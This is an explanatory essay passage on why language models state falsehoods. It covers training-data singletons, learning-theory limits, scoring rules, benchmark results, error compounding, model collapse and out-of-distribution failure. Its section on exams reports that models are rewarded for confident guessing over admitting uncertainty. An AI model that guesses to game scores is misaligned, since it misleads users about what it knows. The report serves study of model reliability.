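Suppose users ask a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, asking about each person equally often. The model has learned 800 birthdays perfectly. For the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", though the training data always give the date.

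For the 800 familiar people, the software makes no mistakes in the quiz. For the other 200, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the software rejects them all. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true dates, which means it fails on half of these quiz questions, and err_iiv is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The 800 familiar dates are the only answers above the threshold. They make up 80% of the model's answers and 80% of the training answers, so δ is zero. The limit is

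err ≥ 2 × 10% − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 19.5%.

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The KL divergence bound, q ≤ 1 − exp(−KL), gives an upper limit on the same error rate. It applies to falsehoods here because the training answers contain none. For one person in five, the model gives the true date a probability of only 1/365, so the divergence is 0.2 × ln 365, or 1.18 nats per question, and the error rate is at most 69%. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would make no errors. The in-distribution argument therefore holds for a perfect match, but for arbitrary facts, even a close match requires information that a finite sample of text doesn't contain.

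This does not imply that models often produce garbled text, and Kalai and colleagues write that the best models rarely do. Their theorem still holds if nonsense counts as an error, but it then sets a minimum for the combined rate of nonsense and falsehoods, which a model could meet with falsehoods alone.

### Facts that appear once

Researchers can estimate how many birthdays a model will lack by counting those that appear exactly once in its training data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, the data might mention birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two private people once each, in their obituaries. If each mention is removed in turn, the other nine fail to include the same person in two cases out of ten. So the chance that an eleventh mention would concern somebody new is roughly 20%. This estimate is crude with only ten mentions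 but good with a very large collection.

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a well-calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The correction for N matters in small collections. With a million examples it helps to lower the minimum from 20% to about 8%, but with a billion the minimum is about 19%. The paper also describes a calibrated method that errs at most about 20% of the time, so the general minimum can't be much higher.

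A model could perfectly memorise the facts that appear once in its training data, such as those in an obituary, and still have no basis for answering a question about someone the data doesn't mention. The facts that appear once therefore aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Their number only indicates how many people the data leaves out.

The theorem assumes that each person's date is random and independent of everyone else's, which is nearly true of birthdays. The birthplace of Shanahan's minor botanist is less random, since a Norwegian name makes Norway more likely, though it hardly narrows down the town. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mention them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails, but if users ask mainly about celebrities, the model will make fewer errors than the theorem predicts,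 because models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong.

Other falsehoods are not caused by missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 always answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds one D.

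The theorem also covers errors that arise because the model is too limited to fit the data. The paper's simplest case is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", the model is wrong at least half the time. Improving the model removes this error without any new data, but isn't enough to supply a stranger's birthday.

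### Models that never state a falsehood

Some models avoid the limit. A model that repeats random documents from error-free training data never errs, and neither does one that answers "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful model, which combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" whenever neither has the answer. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore treats the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception.

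The limit does not constrain these models because their δ is large. Suppose the model in the birthday example answers "I don't know" for all 200 unfamiliar people. That answer is above the threshold and makes up 20% of the model's output, but it never occurs in the training answers. So δ is 20%, and the limit falls below zero. Abstaining worsens the fit, because the model gives the true dates of these 200 people a probability of zero. Its log loss is therefore infinite, whereas an even spread over 365 dates gives a loss of only 5.9 nats for each person.

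But a large δ doesn't guarantee honesty. A model that picks one random date for each unfamiliar person and always gives that date has almost the same δ, and is still wrong about nearly 20% of the people.

The theorem allows for a language model that never states a falsehood, but a base model that fits its data as well as it can will state some unless the data cover every fact that users ask about. Human writing probably makes the problem worse, because people who don't know somebody's birthday usually write nothing about it. The web therefore has many birthdays but rarely shows anyone saying they don't know one.

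### New and valid strings without end

A model that only repeats its data is of little use, so it matters whether a learner can produce strings that are both new and valid. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in 2024 as a game that never ends. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues describe the rules in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025). An adversary secretly picks a language from a list that the learner also has. A language is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. At each step the adversary reveals one string from the language, eventually revealing all of them, and the learner replies with a string that hasn't appeared yet. The learner succeeds if only finitely many of its replies fall outside the language.

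Earlier researchers required the learner to identify the language, which is impossible even for some simple lists of candidate languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can produce new valid strings for any list of candidates, including an infinite one.

A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose the strings are the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and the language contains either all of them or all except one. At any point, infinitely many numbers haven't appeared, and the learner can't tell whether one of them is missing from the language or just hasn't appeared yet. But it can eventually stop making mistakes by never producing the smallest number it hasn't seen. If no number is missing, it never makes a mistake. If 7 is missing, it makes no more mistakes once 1 to 6 have appeared, because 7 is then always the smallest unseen number.

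Because of this caution, the learner always holds back a valid number when none is missing. If it stopped holding numbers back, it might produce the missing one when there is one. True statements present the same difficulty, because a statement that doesn't occur in the data may be false, or it may be true but not written down by anyone.

In the toy case the learner gives up only one number at a time, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method draws on an ever smaller part of the language. Mehrotra and colleagues note that under these rules, a program that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on counts as a successful generator of English. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas later studied the trade-off between validity and breadth. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training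 data will either produce invalid strings or miss part of the valid range. Drawing the examples at random, instead of letting an adversary choose them, doesn't make full breadth easier.

But the loss of breadth can be moderate. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that a newer method by Kleinberg and Wei eventually produces at least half of the language, whichever list the language comes from. No method can guarantee more, because the learner is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which can make up the other half.

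Panigrahi and colleagues then let the learner make mistakes forever and ask how frequent those mistakes have to be. A learner that errs at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many mistakes, but their share of all steps shrinks to zero. For every rate above zero, the researchers construct a collection of languages that some learner can generate with mistakes at that rate, but that no learner can generate with mistakes at a lower rate. They also construct a collection for which no learner can guarantee a single valid string.

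This hierarchy has little direct bearing on real text, because it exists only among uncountable collections, which have too many languages to fit on even an infinite list. The languages that a computer program could enumerate all fit on one infinite list, and for such lists Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method makes only finitely many mistakes.

### From endless games to real models

That guarantee doesn't limit how long the learner can keep making mistakes, and since nobody corrects the learner, it can't tell when it has made its last one. A real model learns from a finite amount of text and has to answer questions as soon as its developers release it. The guarantee also doesn't cover unfamiliar birthdays, because a learner that has seen ten birthdays can combine them into endless new true sentences without ever giving an eleventh.

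The theory also depends on clean data. Mehrotra and colleagues let the adversary mix in strings from outside the language. A learner can still succeed for every list if the share of these false examples shrinks to zero. But if false examples keep coming, however rarely, no learner can also guarantee reasonable breadth for every list. They recover that guarantee by assuming that simpler examples tend to come before harder ones, as in some training schedules. The share of false examples must still shrink to zero, which seems unlikely for web text.

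The birthday theorem is closer to practice because it predicts an error rate, though Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The prediction is for base models. Chatbots have had further training, which can increase δ so that the limit no longer applies, so their remaining falsehoods need another explanation.

### Exams that reward guessing

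Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 80% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test without guessing. The model that answers "I don't know" to the rest scores 80%, and the one that guesses scores about 85%, so a developer who picks models by their scores will pick the one that guesses.

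The researchers examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions suggested that graders might rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability c of being right, the expected score is

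c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing pays only if the guess is more than 90% likely to be right. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

Further training does remove some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which human raters can recognise more easily than an incorrect birthday for someone they don't know.

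A chatbot with web access can look the birthday up, and the researchers agree that search reduces hallucinations. But they argue that the incentive to guess remains whenever a search finds nothing conclusive. Search may also do little to prevent errors such as miscounted letters.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises a certain kind of score, but they don't measure how strongly such scores influence training. A developer could publish accuracy figures and still train its models to answer "I don't know". They expect a few hallucination tests to make little difference while the main tests reward guessing. Results from one such test now allow a rough check of this.

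### Hallucination rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one, and a refusal changes nothing. The net score runs from −100 to 100. This scoring rule corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, although Kalai and colleagues would also want the question to state the target.

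The company's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A rate of 70% means that 70% of those responses were wrong answers, not that 70% of all the model's answers were wrong. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

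The table combines these results with figures from the test's first version. Those figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026) for the Claude models and from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* for Gemini 3. The shares of wrong and missing answers follow from the published figures, as does the share of correct answers for Gemini 4 Carbon. All numbers are rounded.

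| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

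On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, about nine points above Gemini 4 Carbon. But Carbon had the highest net score because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Excluding partial answers, about 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The questions are difficult, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

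The best net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Version 1.1 is harder for most models because the company removed questions that had become too easy, yet Carbon scored 54. Gemini's hallucination rate fell from 88% to 11% between the two generations in the table. The questions differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop. Developers can evidently reduce wrong guesses a great deal, even while most tests reward guessing.

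Anthropic's models moved slightly in the other direction. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the shares of correct and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change. This is consistent with the newer model answering a few more questions and getting half of the extra ones right, which is the break-even rate for guessing on this test. Anthropic reports a similar change in Mythos 5.1. On questions it had to answer without looking anything up, it abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score. These two cases fit Kalai and colleagues' expectation better than Gemini's does.

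Models make fewer errors when they can search the web and the questions come from ordinary use. In August 2025, OpenAI published figures for ChatGPT conversations with browsing switched on. For GPT-5's reasoning model, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim was 4.8%, down from 22.0%. These are shares of claims and of whole responses, so they aren't comparable with the hallucination rates in the table.

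Models occasionally get even easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) reported on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Perfect consistency is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time has only about a 90% chance of answering correctly a hundred times in a row. But facts that appear only once in the training data can't explain mistakes in simple arithmetic, because arithmetic follows a rule that a model can learn.

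## Whether errors build up when a model reads its own output

LeCun's argument about drift assumes that each token has some chance e of making the answer wrong. The chance that an answer of n tokens is wholly correct is then

(1 − e)^n.

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 1%, half of all answers have gone wrong after about 70 tokens, or two or three sentences. If e is 0.1%, it takes about 700 tokens. Computer scientist Brando Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing can undo an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to the blog post *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

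Dropping only the assumption that errors are independent can change the result greatly. Suppose one text in ten has an error rate of 10% per token and the other nine have no errors. The average rate is still 1%, but 90% of 500-token texts have no errors, whereas the formula gives less than 1%.

### An improbable text can still make sense

In the debate over *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the commenter who defended LeCun also made a stronger argument, which doesn't require any single token to be wrong. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's distribution. The entropy H of each is the average surprise per token of its own text. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−n·H_p) under p. A typical text from the model has a probability under p of about exp(−n·(KL(q‖p) + H_q)). The difference per token is

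τ = KL(q‖p) + H_q − H_p.

If τ is above zero, the model's text becomes exponentially less probable than human text as it gets longer, by a factor of exp(nτ). The commenter thought τ had to be positive, because KL divergence is never negative and an imperfect model should be less certain of the next word than a perfect one.

That seems right for plain sampling from GPT-2. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 22.7 on the model's own samples and 12.4 on human text, so H_q is about 3.12 nats per token and H_p is at most about 2.52. τ is therefore at least 0.6, which means a typical 100-token sample is at least 10²⁶ times less probable under the human distribution than a typical human text.

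The premise can fail at low temperature. Suppose the human distribution is the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the model always produces heads. The model's entropy is zero, its divergence from the coin is 0.511 nats per flip, and the coin's entropy is 0.673 nats. So τ is −0.162, and the model's sequence is more probable under the human distribution than a typical human sequence, even though a typical human sequence is about 40% tails.

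A positive τ doesn't mean that the model's text is nonsense. Suppose people write "large" 90% of the time and "big" 10% of the time, and a model uses each half the time. Then τ is 0.88 nats per choice. After 100 such choices, the model's text is about 10³⁸ times less probable than a typical human one, but a reader would notice only that it uses "big" unusually often. The post's author similarly replied that a good imitation of a person doesn't have to reproduce that person's life and only has to take each step as such a person might. On this view, the thing to measure is how good the next token is, given the text so far.

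This reply doesn't resolve the commenter's underlying worry. A model has to continue text that people would almost never write, and its training doesn't directly show it how. But nearly every human document is also new, and models continue those well enough. The worry therefore depends on whether the model's own text differs from human text in ways that make the next token worse.

### Slips and recoveries

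Miranda suggests replacing the third assumption with a chain that has two states, on track and off track. At each token, a text that is on track slips with probability a, and a text that is off track recovers with probability b. Starting on track, the chance of being on track after n tokens is

b/(a + b) + a/(a + b) · (1 − a − b)^n.

The second term soon becomes negligible, so the formula's value stays close to b/(a + b) however long the text gets. The table uses a slip rate of 1%.

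| Tokens written | On track, no recovery | On track, 1% recovery | On track, 20% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| 70 | 49.5% | 62.2% | 95.2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50.0% | 95.2% |

With 20% recovery, a 500-token text still slips about five times and spends about 24 tokens off track. Its chance of never slipping is the same 0.7% as before, so the two models differ only if a corrected slip does no lasting harm. A corrected slip is harmless in a chain of thought that ends in the right answer, but in a printed proof the wrong lines would still spoil the result.

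LeCun's critics in the post made the same point without the algebra. One argued that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. The commenter replied that this refutes the claim about factual mistakes but not the one about improbable text.

Miranda proposes to measure how often a system succeeds at different output lengths and see which error model fits better, but has published no results. The system would include a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, that can reject a bad step so the language model tries again. If the recovery model fits better, the useful comparison would be between language models with and without a verifier, and there would be less reason to abandon autoregressive models.

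In *Why Energy-Based Models?*, a draft from June 2026, Miranda offers a different explanation for the success of autoregressive models. Developers may have used more data, more computing power and further training to make the error rate so low that errors rarely matter in text of the length people need. This is also a hypothesis, and both explanations could be true.

### Why success rates alone can't decide

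The largest collection of data on success and length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes, then estimates the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.)

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) showed that a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human explains these data fairly well. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. By February 2026, Ord had changed position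 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton fitted curves in which the risk can rise or fall during a task. The best fit for every model had the risk falling.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and half have a 10% risk. At the first step the average risk is 5.5%. After 50 steps nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the survivors is about 1.1%, even though the risk within each task never changed. Miranda's test would have the same problem if the longer outputs came from different tasks than the shorter ones.

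Zhao learns more by using repeated attempts at the same task. If the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task does, because the total time at risk is the same. If the risk rises as a task goes on, both one-hour attempts should succeed more often than the two-hour attempt, because neither reaches the riskier second hour.

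Zhao's estimates point to a rising risk for all five of the strongest models in METR's first data release. In the newer release, they point to a rising risk for three of the five strong models that allowed the most careful version of the test, and for none of the strong models when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The result assumes that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty for AI. If they don't, a rising risk might only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths and insert errors on purpose.

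METR's data contradicts the assumption that errors are independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. These tasks are close to the agent's 50% horizon, and METR usually makes six attempts at each. If each attempt were a separate coin flip, all six would succeed on only about one task in 64. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent can't do, rather than from random errors that could happen on any task.

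### When the model can see its mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet without a chain of thought, even the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

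The researchers then replaced some of the model's earlier answers in the history with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. LeCun's defenders predicted this effect, since a model trained to continue text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models handled a long history better, but errors in it still made them less accurate.

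Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were an exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models favor correct answers over likely continuations, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history may have reduced its influence. Neither explanation involves a closer fit to human text.

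In a related test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in one turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Without a chain of thought, even very large models failed beyond six steps. If the error rate were constant and models could not recover from errors, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. This makes Miranda's hypothesis about low error rates plausible for simple steps.

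The remaining errors are often concentrated in a few places. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had models solve a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places, and gave them the correct strategy in the prompt. Most moves had almost no errors, but on the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The hard moves differed between models.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a similar claim about ordinary text. They argue that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become nearly free of errors as the text goes on. With 90 such key tokens in a text of 1,000 and an error rate of 1% on each, the text is wholly correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. But if the key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, the chance that the whole text is correct still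 decays exponentially with length, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not measure it on a single set of texts.

### Finding and fixing errors

Voting can remove errors that are rare and random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system makes a separate call to the model for each move and repeats the call, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer is several votes ahead. Suppose each answer is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. Without voting, about half the attempts would fail within 700 moves. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move, so the chance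 of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%.

Voting doesn't help on a move that the model usually gets wrong, because the wrong answer wins. Since each call receives only the current position, nothing later can reveal the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, which gave it a chance to discover the consequences of a bad move. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, a size at which voting on isolated moves failed.

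Models are worse at finding their own errors without help. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four fairly small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the location of the error was known. Expressions of doubt inserted from outside did steer the text away from wrong paths, so the paper attributes the failure mainly to the models not detecting their errors.

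LeCun's defender had proposed training on a huge collection of model mistakes followed by corrections. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested a small version of this with artificial mistakes, on tasks that included 4 × 4 Sudoku, and it didn't get the models to correct themselves. The recovery rate in the two-state model therefore depends on a skill that models can lack, and examples of mistakes a model didn't make itself may not teach it.

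Long outputs can also lead to errors even when the reasoning is right. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models solved a mathematics problem and then copied a value from a list in the prompt. They copied less accurately after the reasoning, and giving them the exact beginning of the right entry only partly restored their accuracy.

### A week of work

Agents nevertheless complete much longer tasks than they did when LeCun made the argument. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's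 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

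These horizons aren't measured in tokens, but a week of programming surely takes an agent far more than 700 tokens. If it takes 100,000, a 50% success rate without any recovery would require no more than one fatal error in about 144,000 tokens. Recovery probably accounts for part of the agents' success. When METR's researchers read transcripts of failed attempts for their 2025 paper, they found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which had tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

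METR's agents can also get outside feedback by running their code and reading the error messages. They do worse when feedback is scarce. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Success on long tasks is therefore strong evidence that errors needn't make a model fail, but weaker evidence about a model that reads only its own output.

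### Models talking to each other

When two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, the model reads almost only its own output. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on 200 such conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, each 30 turns long. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, almost 96 times on average. The conversations typically moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual themes. Many ended in Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

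These conversations converged, whereas compounding random errors would have scattered them in different directions. A slight tendency towards warmth or philosophy in each reply could explain this, because the other copy shares the tendency and builds on it. Each message follows naturally from the one before, but the whole conversation ends in a way human conversations rarely do. The two-state model doesn't describe this well, because the conversation contains no slip for either copy to correct.

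Claude Opus 4 was trained further after the base model stage, so the experiment can't show whether imitating human text alone would produce the same result. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models changed personality more than smaller ones over long conversations, and suggest that models drift towards mistakes in much the same way.

### Training on the output of earlier models

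The same feedback can happen more slowly when people publish text written by models and developers train new models on it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each generation of models is trained only on the previous generation's output. They call the result model collapse.

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human text. The first model trains on 1,000 words sampled from that text, and each later model trains on 1,000 words sampled from the model before it. The chance that the first sample doesn't contain the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the word is missing, a model that only copies frequencies will never produce it, and neither will any of its successors. LeCun's third assumption is correct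 in this case, because nothing in the later data can restore the word. Real models smooth their probabilities, so they may keep the word, but smoothing also adds errors, which the next model learns.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text produced by the one before. Given the opening of a passage about medieval building, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but they also produced strange sequences that it would almost never have generated. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the model got only slightly worse.

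Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that model collapse comes entirely from discarding earlier data. On the real web, new text joins the old text instead of replacing it. They analysed linear regression, which fits a line or plane to data. If each generation replaces the data, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is a smaller share of the total each time, and the i-th generation adds an error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first generation. The loss of small language models trained on children's stories also rose when synthetic text replaced the originals, but not when the researchers kept all the text.

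A bounded error can still be larger than necessary. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) also analysed regression and found that a fixed share of flawed synthetic data, even a small one, can stop additional data from bringing the error down to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that researchers have used eight different definitions of collapse and that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as throwing away all the human data.

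By late 2026, the web had contained chatbot text for about four years, and the length of software tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, was still doubling every few months. This counts against the prediction that such text would soon ruin new models. It is weaker evidence about whether models are slowly losing things like rare words, minority dialects and unusual opinions, because software tasks would hardly reveal those losses.

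## What models do with inputs unlike their training data

A model that has lost a minority dialect, or never learned it, still produces a reply when a user writes in that dialect. Training directly adjusts the model's probabilities only for inputs in the training data, and its effect on other inputs is a by-product.

Suppose every text in the four-word toy language begins with "cats" or "dogs". Training then never tests what the model would put after an opening "bark". A model that always continues it with "sleep" can have exactly the same log loss as one that always continues it with "bark". Which continuation the trained model gives therefore depends on how the network happens to generalize from other openings.

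An input that is merely rare has little more influence. If a model answered one prompt in a billion with 600 completely random tokens, its average divergence would rise by only about 0.000005 nats per text.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give a limit on a model's average loss when the test questions differ from the training examples:

loss on test questions ≤ loss on training examples + 2B·Δ + B·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

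Here B is the largest possible loss on one example and n is the number of training examples. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of examples. If one test question in 100 is of a kind that never occurred in training and the rest are as before, Δ is 0.01 and the middle term adds 2% of B. If half of them are, the middle term alone equals B, and the formula rules out nothing. (Strictly, the last term applies only to a model that somebody chose without using the n examples, but the middle term doesn't depend on this.)

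So the formula allows a model to fail on inputs far from its training data but doesn't predict that it will, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Rotating and shifting letters

Zhao and colleagues invented a small language so that they knew exactly what their models had seen in training. Each question gives a string of letters and usually two operations. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so HUSP becomes UHFC. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so UHFC becomes HFCU. The model has to write the result of the first operation as a chain of thought, and then the final answer.

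When the pair of operations was familiar, the whole output was correct every time. When the pair was new but both operations were familiar, it was correct 0.01% of the time. When an operation was new, it was never correct. The table shows three of the failures.

| The training data had only | Test question | Model's step and answer | Correct step and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then shift | HUSP: rotate, rotate | UHFC, HFCU | UHFC, HUSP |
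| Letters from A to M | NNNQ: shift, rotate | AACE, NNPR | NNQN, AADA |
| Strings of four letters | IGLLQ: rotate, shift | TYY, TYYV | VTYYD, TYYDV |

These errors are systematic. For HUSP, the model rotated the letters correctly, then correctly applied a shift that the prompt hadn't asked for. For NNNQ, it replaced the unfamiliar letters with familiar ones and rotated those correctly. Given five-letter strings, it answered with four letters. Models trained only on four-letter strings got none right at lengths of two, three, five or six.

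After training on three of the four possible pairs of operations, a model wrote the correct intermediate step for "shift, shift" every time but almost always followed it with a wrong answer. The rare successes were coincidences. For a string such as ANAN, rotating and shifting both give NANA, so a model that picks the wrong operation still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, about 0.006%, which is close to the measured success rate.

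A model that had learned "rotate, then shift" answered every "shift, then rotate" question correctly but got the intermediate step wrong each time. The two operations give the same result in either order, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the errors.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the tests on models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, which matters because small models may be a poor guide to large ones. They also fine-tuned two models that already had ordinary training, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. On new pairs of familiar operations, Llama was right 8.5% of the time and Qwen 0.01%. Both scored about zero when an operation was new. Small changes to the format also lowered their accuracy. With a noise level of 5% in the questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 100% to 32% and Qwen's to 10%.

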